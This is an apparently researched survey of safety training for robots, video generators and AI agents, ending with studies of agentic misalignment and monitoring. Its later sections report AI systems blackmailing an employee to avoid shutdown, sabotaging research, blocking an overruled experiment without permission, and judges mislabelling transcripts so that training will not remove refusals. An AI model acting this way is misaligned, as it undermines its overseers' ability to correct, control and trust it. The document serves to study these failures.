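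Most safety training for robots keeps safety separate from the task. Each step earns a reward *r* and incurs a safety cost *c*, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The policy should then solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where *d* is the highest average cost the developer will accept and γ discounts later steps, as before.

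A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the developer has to guess its size. If finishing a task earns 10 points and each collision loses 1, a policy that finishes after five collisions still nets 5 points. The usual solution, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the penalty during training. It maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below.

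A limit on the average safety penalty can't rule out rare disasters. If the limit is 25, a policy can meet it with 99 rollouts that have no penalty and one with a penalty of 2,500, or with a penalty of 100 on a quarter of its rollouts and none on the rest.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with a limit of 25 on average cost per rollout and called any rollout with a cost above 100 a catastrophe. With the standard Lagrangian method, 14.0% of test rollouts were catastrophes in the easiest traffic, which can happen without exceeding the limit. In the hardest traffic, 31.6% were catastrophes. That alone puts the average cost above 31, so these policies also exceeded the limit.

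### Failures in simulated homes

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied the constrained formulation to vision-language-action models. The robot searched for objects and picked them up in a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes. The scenes included tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects crowded around the target, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The unsafe examples came from the robot's own attempts, so they were on-policy.

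The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that used reinforcement learning for task success alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Safety cost, FLaRe | Safety cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total safety violations fell by about 84%, and success improved slightly. On the hardest task, though, the robot still committed about eight violations per attempt. Each violation counts as 1 regardless of severity, so bumping into a wall adds as much to the total as knocking a knife off a table.

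These results come from simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) reports that training one policy with SafeVLA's method produced 4,282 unsafe rollouts. At five minutes per rollout and $50 an hour, producing them on a real arm would take 357 hours and cost about $17,800 before any repairs. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but the damage and the danger to anyone nearby are stronger reasons to stay in simulation.

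### Predicting collisions

SafeDojo trains a robot's policy inside a learned video model, which avoids further collisions during policy training. For each group of four tasks, the video model first trains on 1,500 rollouts from a physics simulator, half of which contain collisions. A small network then learns to use the video model's internal state and the robot's next eight movements to predict the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

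The safety cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, so a brief dangerous moment still counts in a long rollout. GRPO then uses the combined advantage

$$A^{\text{safe}} = A^{\text{reward}} - \eta\, A^{\text{cost}}$$

in which reward and cost have separate advantages. The weight η rises when the average predicted cost exceeds 0.2 and falls otherwise.

The SafeDojo paper tests several methods on 16 simulated tasks with obstacles. It also includes five tasks on real Franka arms, each with a box in the way and ten trials. To adapt to the real arms, SafeDojo used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe real data.

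One of the rivals was AEGIS, from *VLSA* (2025), which leaves the model unchanged and corrects unsafe actions while the robot is running. *VLSA* objects that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft goal and sets no hard limit on what the robot may do. Another rival was WoVR, the learned simulator from Jiang and colleagues, which has no safety cost.

| Method | Simulation: no collision | Simulation: completed safely | Real arms: completed | Real arms: completed safely |
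|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 63.9% | 39.0% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS | 81.5% | 28.5% | 18% | 16% |
| WoVR | 59.5% | 37.6% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeVLA's method | 71.3% | 45.0% | 40% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 53.3% | 76% | 70% |

A robot can complete its tasks and still often act unsafely. WoVR completed 33 of the 50 real trials but touched the box in 22 of those 33. SafeDojo completed 38 and touched the box in three. AEGIS avoided the most collisions in simulation but completed the fewest tasks.

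SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA is less certain than the real trials suggest. When the team moved the simulated obstacles to unfamiliar places, the two methods completed 49.6% and 49.5% of attempts safely. There were also only ten real trials per task.

The constraint applies only to predicted cost. For one policy the team examined, the predicted cost averaged 0.10, well below the limit of 0.2, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that a deployed robot would meet the original safety constraint. The predictor also learned only whether contact occurred, so it can't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

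### The last moment to recover

By the time a robot hits something, the mistake that caused the collision may be several steps old. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to find the boundary between states from which the robot can still avoid harm and states from which it can't. They start with a safety margin ℓ(*s*), which is positive when the current situation is safe and negative when it isn't. Leaving out the discount for later steps, the value of a state is

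$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

*V* is the worst margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from now on. If an arm is 3 cm from a glass and needs 5 cm to stop, the current margin is still positive, but *V* is negative because a collision is unavoidable.

ShieldVLA trains a second network to estimate this value for each action. When the estimate is above a threshold, the policy trains only on the task reward. When it is below, the policy trains only to get back to safety. This lets the robot act cautiously near the boundary without becoming more cautious everywhere else.

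The margin comes from a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, which rates each camera frame. For navigation, it rates how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards one or touching it, how hidden the obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A calibration step converts the weighted total of these ratings into a margin. It uses one label per rollout, recording whether anything unsafe happened, which replaces labelling every step by hand. The vision-language model isn't needed after training.

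Across five simulated environments, Tayal and Nambi report a 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA, and the share of attempts completed without any violation rose by 0.13 on average. The costs in their results table imply a smaller reduction, 55% if the costs are summed across environments or about 47% if the five reductions are averaged. The reduction in individual environments ranged from 21% to 74%.

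Part of ShieldVLA's gain came from switching between reward and safety. On a simulated wheeled robot, it reached 54% safe success with a cost of 6.9, compared with 33% and 7.8 when the same safety estimate served as an ordinary penalty. The detailed ratings had a more mixed effect. Replacing them with a plain collision signal on the same robot lowered the cost to 2.8 but also cut safe success to 31%.

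All the unsafe examples came from simulated rollouts, and Tayal and Nambi list testing on physical robots as a next step. They also say the method needs enough experience near the boundary, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare. This is a serious limitation because the boundary is supposed to prevent rare, severe events.

### Safety gains without foresight

ShieldVLA depends on a vision-language model detecting danger before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a description, can do this in simulated driving. They gave it descriptions of desirable situations and of dangerous ones, such as a car about to crash into a barrier. CLIP's score for the desirable descriptions added to the reward, and its score for the dangerous ones helped set the penalty λ.

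| Setting | Catastrophes, standard method | Catastrophes, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy traffic | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium traffic | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard traffic | 31.6% | 19.4% |

Chance would not easily explain the improvement in hard traffic, but some of it may have come from driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of rollouts had no safety cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

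Tetteh and Fleming then checked whether any CLIP score rose in the 40 steps before a collision. Their measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect warning. Every result was between 0.15 and 0.50, so the scores tended to be lower before a collision than at other times. They ran this check on a simulated race track, not in the traffic where safety had improved.

The method averaged the danger scores over thousands of steps before using them in the penalty. The average doesn't show when the danger appeared, so even a perfect warning wouldn't have improved the penalty. ShieldVLA keeps the timing because it scores each frame and learns from what followed. The CLIP result therefore doesn't count directly against ShieldVLA, but it shows that a lower accident rate isn't evidence that the judge can predict accidents.

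### Learning from recorded failures

A developer who already has recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour can train without new rollouts. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) argue for this in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* because online collection "can be unsafe or prohibitively expensive".

Their method, PreSA, uses pairs of short recordings. A label shows which recording did the task better, and each one also has a label *y*, which is +1 if it is safe and −1 if it isn't. The method uses the policy's own probabilities to classify recordings as safe or unsafe:

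$$p(\text{label } y \mid \text{recording}) = \sigma\big(y\,[\psi - z]\big)$$

Here ψ measures how much more probable the recorded actions are now than under the starting policy, and *z* is the average of ψ over the recordings. Training fits the preferences while keeping the average of *p* above a set level. This makes safe behaviour more probable and unsafe behaviour less probable, much as DPO does with preferred and rejected answers.

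PreSA kept the safety cost within the limit on 14 of the 17 simulated tasks that Gong and colleagues list in detail. Imitating only the safe recordings did so on 7, so the unsafe recordings were useful. The results with real human labels were less reassuring. In simulated highway driving, people judged 85% of PreSA's behaviour safe, compared with 77% and 63% for two rival methods, but that still left 15% unsafe.

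Gong and colleagues prove that, given enough recordings, a policy's safety score on them will be close to its score on other recordings of the same kind. They conclude that a policy that is safe by this measure will probably stay safe in use. This conclusion is too strong, because the trained policy's own actions will lead to situations that may differ from those in the recordings. They didn't test PreSA on a real robot.

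### Three thousand trials without a failure

Cost limits testing as well as training. Suppose a robot fails in a share *p* of attempts. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a robot fails in at most 0.1% of attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, these trials take 100 hours and cost $5,000 at $50 an hour. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 trials to show the same bound.

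| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at two minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.7 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

SafeDojo ran ten trials for each task. Even ten successes would be consistent with a failure rate of one in four. A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high, since a robot that does 100 tasks a day would fail about once every ten days.

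The bound applies only to the version of the policy that the developer tested, under similar conditions. Three thousand trials in one kitchen provide little evidence about the failure rate in another, and the developer would have to repeat the trials after any further training. A developer could afford $5,000 for a final test but would be unlikely to spend it after every update. Simulation makes such tests much cheaper, but the bound then applies to the failure rate in the simulator.

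### Harmful video

A video generator can produce a harmful clip without hurting anyone, as long as nobody outside the project sees it. At the earlier estimates of 43 cents to generate a clip and 8 cents to rate it, 3,000 clips would cost about $1,500, and a developer could generate them in parallel. Failures are much easier to collect for video than for robots, though people may have to watch the harmful clips.

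*SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early collection of this kind. It contains 57,333 clips that several models generated from 14,711 prompts, nearly half of which were likely to lead to harmful clips. Annotators checked each clip for 12 kinds of harm, including violence, child abuse and racial discrimination, and found at least one kind in 23.7% of the clips. They also compared 51,691 pairs of clips, judging separately which was more helpful and which was less harmful.

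The separate judgements matter because the two goals often conflict. For potentially harmful prompts, the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences disagreed 53% of the time. A clip that closely follows a violent request is helpful in the narrow sense that it shows what was asked for. A single preference label would hide that conflict, and training on it could make the generator better at carrying out such requests.

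Dai and colleagues used the data to train a moderation model to detect harm, to train a language model to rewrite prompts, and to fine-tune the generator itself. Only the fine-tuning changes what the generator has learned.

Later work also explores safeguards that don't require training the generator. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) steers a video model's internal representations during generation. It also cites SafeWatch, a separate model that checks videos against a safety policy and explains its verdicts.

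Developers can also remove harmful material from the training data, which makes it harder for the model to depict, although the model may still combine harmless elements into something harmful. A prompt filter can stop a request before the model uses any computing power on it. An output filter can catch harm that the prompt didn't reveal, but only after the clip has been generated.

Output filters suit video much better than robots. A service can delete a clip before the user sees it, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that no content filter can correct a harmful physical action afterwards. A robot's filter has to act before the robot moves, as AEGIS does, and quickly enough to be useful.

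Harm may also be easier to detect automatically than poor motion. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed closely with people about which clips were harmful, but not about which clip in a pair was better. They suggest that a single frame is usually enough to recognise harm. But a clip that looks harmless alone can be harmful as an answer to a particular prompt, so the filter should see both the clip and the prompt.

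Many generators now animate a start image that the user supplies. This makes filtering harder, because a harmless sentence can become a harmful request when paired with the wrong image. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests this with 392 pairs of prompts and start images. It evaluated five generators with attacks and defences, and found a trade-off between safety and video quality.

It is hard to say how much commercial developers rely on training and how much on filters. The research more often focuses on safeguards outside the generator's training, and VideoReward, the typical judge described earlier, does not score videos for harm. *Video Generation Models* lists safety-aware generation among the field's open challenges.

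Slow or expensive sampling doesn't appear to explain this. Dai and colleagues complain about the cost of human labels, and *Video Generation Models* calls supervision "scarce and expensive" when discussing labels for how a clip changes over time. Filters also have a practical advantage unrelated to the expense of sampling or labels, since a developer can update them when a new kind of misuse appears without retraining the generator.

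## Safety training and monitoring of agents with written examples

Like a robot's movements, an agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can do harm that no later filter can undo. An agent's safety therefore depends heavily on training, which developers have often done without letting the agent act.

### Safety training without tools

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how this went wrong for Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in 2025. Nearly all of its safety training used conversations without tools, and the models then misbehaved as agents in fictional tests. In one test, Claude had access to a company's email and learned that an employee who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude sometimes used the affair to blackmail the employee.

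The Anthropic team considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or training for other skills might have encouraged it. The third explanation, which the team favours, is that neither kind of training covered the situation, so the model fell back on patterns from its pretraining data, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. In a test about sabotaging research, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

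Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give a more general reason to expect this gap. A chat question might explain in one paragraph that a company will replace the model tomorrow, then ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent would find the same news in one email among lunch plans, policy documents and project files, and it could copy itself by running a command. They argue, from evidence they call preliminary, that a model's answer to the question is weak evidence of what the agent would do, and that alignment training has the same flaw.

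### Refusals, reasons and advice

The Anthropic team first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios like the tests, each with a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and sampled Claude's responses. They used a judge model to remove the responses that took the unethical route, then trained Sonnet 4 on the rest with supervised fine-tuning. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then added an instruction when sampling the responses, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed it before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones had often not addressed the temptation. With the best instruction, the rate fell to 3%.

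In the most efficient dataset, users face dilemmas and ask Claude for advice, while Claude itself faces no temptations. One user protects a power grid from hackers and wants to let software take more drastic action without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold, asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

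| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that reasoned about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without reviewing the users' questions | not reported | 2% |
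| Advice, without the final rewriting | not reported | 19% |

(The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the result for advice as zero, but the later figures imply about 1%.)

Most of the benefit comes from the final rewriting step. A new copy of Claude reads the conversation alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrites the answer to fit that part better. Without this step, the advice data barely helped.

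Training on the advice data also gave the best results on a broader alignment assessment that doesn't resemble the tests. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can make the test less able to detect a problem.

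These results count partly against Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument, because training on plain conversation changed how the model acted with tools. But the tests were themselves short written simulations, so we can't tell from them how far the improvement extends to real work.

### Documents and stories

Another method starts before the model learns to chat, and changes how it predicts an AI will behave. Claude wrote documents about its constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The team trained a base model, one that has only been through pretraining, on this text as if it were ordinary pretraining data. They then taught it the chat format with a general set of conversations.

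Training on a large set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories didn't mention blackmail. Many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation, with a narrator describing how it set boundaries or dealt with criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

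The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The team suspects that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas training on chats in which Claude states unfamiliar facts about itself may teach it to make things up. Even after this training, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

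These gains would be of little use if later training erased them, so the team put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Three had already been trained on the documents, and they stayed ahead of the fourth throughout.

The team also made the reinforcement learning conversations look more like agent tasks by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions, although the tools were of no use for the users' requests. Misbehaviour in the tests then fell slightly faster.

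### The reason for using written examples

Claude wrote all of this text, so it is synthetic. It is also close to on-policy, since Sonnet 4 was trained on answers that Sonnet 4 wrote, but the added instruction and the rewriting made those answers different from what the model would have written without them.

The cost of rollouts doesn't explain the choice of SFT. The test-like transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, or 12 cents each at Fable 5.2's output price, so 100 GRPO updates with 64 rollouts each would cost about $770. At the same price, the advice data would cost $120, or several times that with the drafts and reviews, and 300 million tokens of documents would cost $12,000.

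Kutasov and colleagues give a different reason for using SFT, which is that it let them try many versions of a dataset quickly. They report that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning when the rewards were right, but the right rewards were hard to get at the time. Selecting responses with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training gave even worse results than selecting them with the judge, probably because the reward model was a poor guide to good behaviour in these scenarios. Reinforcement learning against it would have had the same weakness.

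The team doesn't consider its methods a replacement for good reinforcement learning. The methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the team can't fully explain why the methods work. Claude Opus 4.5, trained with all of the methods, scored 0% on the original tests, but it may still fail in ways those tests don't cover.

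In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later put agents in a fictional AI laboratory where managers overruled their objections to an experiment. Five Claude models did 20 runs each. None secretly sabotaged the experiment, but in 39 of the 100 runs they blocked or changed it without permission and then told the team. For each model, zero cases in 20 runs is still consistent with a true secret sabotage rate of up to 14%.

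The evidence doesn't establish that training that stresses ethical reasons caused the interventions, though a model with strong reasons may act on them when it should only object. Models from OpenAI, Google and others also intervened openly, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs.

### Correcting the model's own answers

None of Anthropic's experiments compares written examples with fresh samples under otherwise equal conditions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Its method trains a model to ignore something in the prompt that shouldn't affect its answer, such as a user's claim that the answer to a multiple-choice question is C.

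A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees the question without the claim. In the SFT version, the teacher answers each question once, and the student learns to give that answer when the claim is present. In the on-policy version, the student reads the question with the claim and writes its own answer *y*. For each token, training reduces

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

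where *x̃* is the prompt with the claim, *x* is the prompt without it, and π_T is the teacher. If the claim makes the student more likely to write "C" than the teacher would be, δ is positive and training makes that token less likely. The teacher writes nothing, so the method needs no demonstrations.

Across three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the untrained versions adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 8.1% after on-policy training. In one example, the on-policy model correctly chose a supplement that a study had linked to lung cancer. The SFT-trained model recalled the study correctly but chose a different answer because the user said an expert had chosen it.

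On one of the three models, SFT also lowered scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by about 7 points at most. This matches the earlier findings on forgetting, although here both methods learned from the same model.

Three on-policy runs took about 48 hours and cost about $50, while six SFT runs took 2.5 hours and cost $9. On-policy training therefore cost roughly ten times as much per run, but it was still cheap enough that the delay would be a better reason to avoid it than the price.

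Han and colleagues used the same method to teach models to give safety warnings. The teacher's prompt included a relevant fact, for example that whole cherry tomatoes are dangerous for a small child, and the student had to recall the fact without being given it. On-policy training beat SFT on two of three models and matched it on the third, though one model became too cautious with harmless questions.

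The method can't teach anything the teacher wouldn't do with a better prompt. Each task also required only a single reply, so the student never had to act in an environment.

### A hidden effect of borrowed text

Training on another model's text can have effects that ordinary tests miss. A language model trained in one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour legitimate, for instance by stating that the user wants insecure code for a class.

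In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that trained models could behave well on standard questions but still misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger that made it resemble the training data. In several experiments, they compared training on a model's own responses with training on another model's. The table gives the average rate of misaligned answers when the prompt contained the trigger.

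| Model and training data | Another model's text | Its own text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for a workshop | 11.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, obvious lies about trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, obvious lies | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, obvious lies | 16.1% | 15.1% |

In the security experiment, the rate on the worst question fell from 29.8% to 0%. On-policy data removed the hidden effect in two settings, reduced it in two others and made almost no difference in a fifth.

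On-policy data gave no such protection when the prompt didn't excuse the bad behaviour, and training on it still reinforced that behaviour. After training on its own bad security advice without the workshop explanation, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 76.8% of standard questions, compared with 56.3% after training on Qwen's advice.

To see whether the effect is gradual, Dubiński and colleagues had five models write lies, then sorted the lies into five groups, from most to least probable under the model in training. Between the first group and the fourth, the hidden misbehaviour rose from 0.2% to 8.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 2.7% to 15.8% for Qwen3-32B.

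After training on Qwen's lies, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when the training data included Qwen's reasoning and 6.3% when the developer had deleted it. This fits Anthropic's finding that reasons matter, but including the reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B.

All these experiments used SFT on small datasets, but they still matter for interpreting the Anthropic results, because a model can score low on a fixed set of tests and still misbehave when it meets a trigger that nobody thought to include. Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study that found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agent tests.

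### Harm that the model rarely tries

On-policy training can reinforce only the responses that a model samples, whether they are good or harmful. If safety training has made a harmful response very unlikely, the model may never sample it, so training may never reinforce it even if it would earn a high reward. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) call this a safety buffer in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*.

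Researchers used GRPO to train 11 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half the users preferred harmful encouragement, for example to keep drinking, and the rest wanted sound advice. The researchers measured how much more each model harmed the first group than the second.

Bigger models did less harm when they acted as therapists, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. But they did more harm when they acted as general advisers (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). The role and the cues in the prompt accounted for much of the reversal. Bigger models were better at responding to an explicit warning that a user was vulnerable, and at noticing from a user's style that flattery would work.

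Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training did about as much harm in the therapy setting as the smallest safety-trained models, so the protection came from safety training, not size. This protection was hard to measure in advance. Three Qwen models showed no sign of the harmful behaviour at first, but one ended up worse than much smaller models.

Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that off-policy training would bypass the buffer, because the data can contain responses the model would never try. The inference is reasonable given how imitation works, but they didn't test it by training a model off-policy.

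The buffer also depends on how many rollouts a run includes. Each run in the study had about 1,500 rollouts with the users who rewarded harm. A harmful response with a probability of one in 100,000 would have had a 1.5% chance of appearing in such a run. In a run with a million of these rollouts, it would appear about ten times, and training could start to reinforce it. Cheaper rollouts therefore weaken the buffer by making larger runs practical.

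### Honesty learned from foreign mistakes

One experiment favours off-policy data. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied a method that trains a model to admit its mistakes. In each example, the assistant answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, the user asks whether it lied, and the assistant tells the truth.

The team trained GPT-4.1 on two versions of this data with the same questions. The wrong answers in the off-policy version were ones the model had never given in ten attempts, while those in the on-policy version were the model's own mistakes.

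The off-policy model was honest in a wider range of situations. In one test, the prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The score was the confession rate for wrong answers minus the rate for correct ones. The off-policy model scored 48 points, while the on-policy model scored 5, which was no better than its score before training. In another test, the model tutored a user while secretly trying to obtain an email address. The off-policy model nearly always admitted this when asked, but the on-policy model admitted it much less reliably.

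This honesty came with a large loss of accuracy. On questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly, the off-policy model was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the on-policy model and 9% for the original. Half the off-policy examples had trained the off-policy model to give answers it had no basis for. The method is therefore suitable only for a separate copy that helps with auditing, not for a model that people will use.

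Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the off-policy model's wider honesty and found support for neither. The first was that the model might believe its own mistakes, so confessing to them would teach it little about lying. But mistakes it made often and mistakes it made rarely gave nearly identical results. The second was that the on-policy model might have learned to disown only its own answers, but it rejected other wrong answers just as often as the off-policy model did. The experiment used one model and mostly a single run of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

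### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement may come from how much each dataset asks the model to change. If a model imitates its own unfiltered samples, the average update is exactly zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only the selection of samples teaches anything. If a filter keeps a share *p* of them, perfect imitation makes each surviving response 1/*p* times as probable. Sonnet 4 resisted temptation in 78% of the tests. If it did the same in the practice scenarios, training on the responses that resisted would make each of them only about 1.3 times as probable. Such a small correction could explain why the rate fell no further than 15%.

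Rewriting isn't limited in this way, because it can produce an answer that the model would almost never give. The model then learns from what changed between the old answer and the new one. In Anthropic's advice data, the change was better reasoning. In the honesty experiment, it included both a lie that the model could recognise as not its own and a false fact, so the model learned some of each.

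The same idea helps explain the Qwen result. Dubiński and colleagues knew that a model learns almost nothing from its own plain samples, so they discarded every response containing a word that began with "a". Only 22% of Qwen's responses passed, which made each remaining response about 4.5 times as probable as before. Training on these "on-policy" responses left about 12% hidden misbehaviour, the same as training on GPT-4.1's text. With another filter, which 45% of Qwen's responses passed, the figures were 2.3% for its own text and 11.5% for GPT-4.1's. The first filter had probably made Qwen's own data rather off-policy. This can't be the full explanation, since 43% of GPT-4.1's responses passed the first filter and it still misbehaved 11.6% of the time.

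Han and colleagues' method avoids the problem of the small correction because the teacher gives feedback on every token, including those in bad answers. Like Anthropic's closely related method, it uses a model with a better prompt to teach the same model without that prompt. Anthropic stores the teacher's answers, while Han and colleagues use the teacher to evaluate the student's answers. Neither group tested both versions on agents with tools, the comparison a developer would most want.

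Text that resembles the model's own writing limits forgetting, and it also seems the safer choice for examples of bad behaviour. When the model rarely shows the behaviour the developer wants, such as careful ethical reasoning, the examples have to differ from what it usually writes. The quality of the rewriting then matters more than who wrote the first draft.

### Detectors trained on staged examples

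Training never removes every failure, so developers also monitor agents while they work. One kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents this activity at some layer of the network, a simple probe computes

$$p(\text{deception}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. A probe takes almost no computing to run, because the model has already produced *h*.

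Getting examples of misbehaviour is the difficult part. Suppose an agent deceives its user in one run out of 10,000. Collecting 500 genuine examples would take five million runs, or $5 million at $1 each, and someone would still have to recognise the deception. In this case the cost of on-policy data is a reason to use alternatives, so developers write the examples, take them from another model or instruct the model to misbehave.

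A probe trained this way may learn the wrong distinction. If all the deceptive examples came from another source and all the honest ones from the model itself, the probe could get a perfect score by detecting unfamiliar text. If the developer told the model to lie, the probe might detect obedience to that instruction, which would be absent when the model lied without being told to.

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) examined this problem for eight behaviours in several models. The method used to produce the training responses could greatly affect probe performance, but the size of the effect varied between behaviours. Probes transferred better for features visible in the text, such as lists, than for behaviours that depend on the model's intention, such as strategic deception. The paper predicts that probes trained on off-policy data may miss genuine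 cases of deception and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), which are among the behaviours developers most want to detect.

Probes trained on off-policy examples from the right domain worked better than probes trained on on-policy examples from a different domain. So for monitoring the meeting agent, staged examples of calendar misuse should be more useful than genuine examples of deception in coding tasks. A partial check is to test a probe on examples where the model has an incentive to misbehave but isn't told to. In the paper, probes that worked on such examples tended to work on on-policy data as well.

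Ordinary runs are plentiful, so a developer can still use real data to measure how often the probe raises a false alarm. If one run in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 90% of deceptive runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would raise about 101 alarms per 10,000 runs, of which only about one would be genuine. The share of deceptive runs that the probe misses is much harder to measure, because the developer lacks the rare examples needed.

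### Judges that consider the consequences

Other monitors are language models that read an agent's transcript and label it. Developers use similar judges to select training examples, as Anthropic did with its test-like scenarios, so a biased judge can affect both training and monitoring.

Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help maintain a surveillance system. Each judge had to say whether the agent had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt also said how the developer would use the labels. The table shows how often two Claude models gave the wrong label as judges.

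| Stated use of the labels | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Train future models not to act like the "non-compliant" examples | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Train future models not to act like the "compliant" examples | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence changed the label. In some of its written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose "compliant" to stop the developer from training that behaviour away. Models from four other developers were wrong in 1% to 14% of cases under the first condition. However, the team chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so other judges might show the same bias on subjects that matter more to them.

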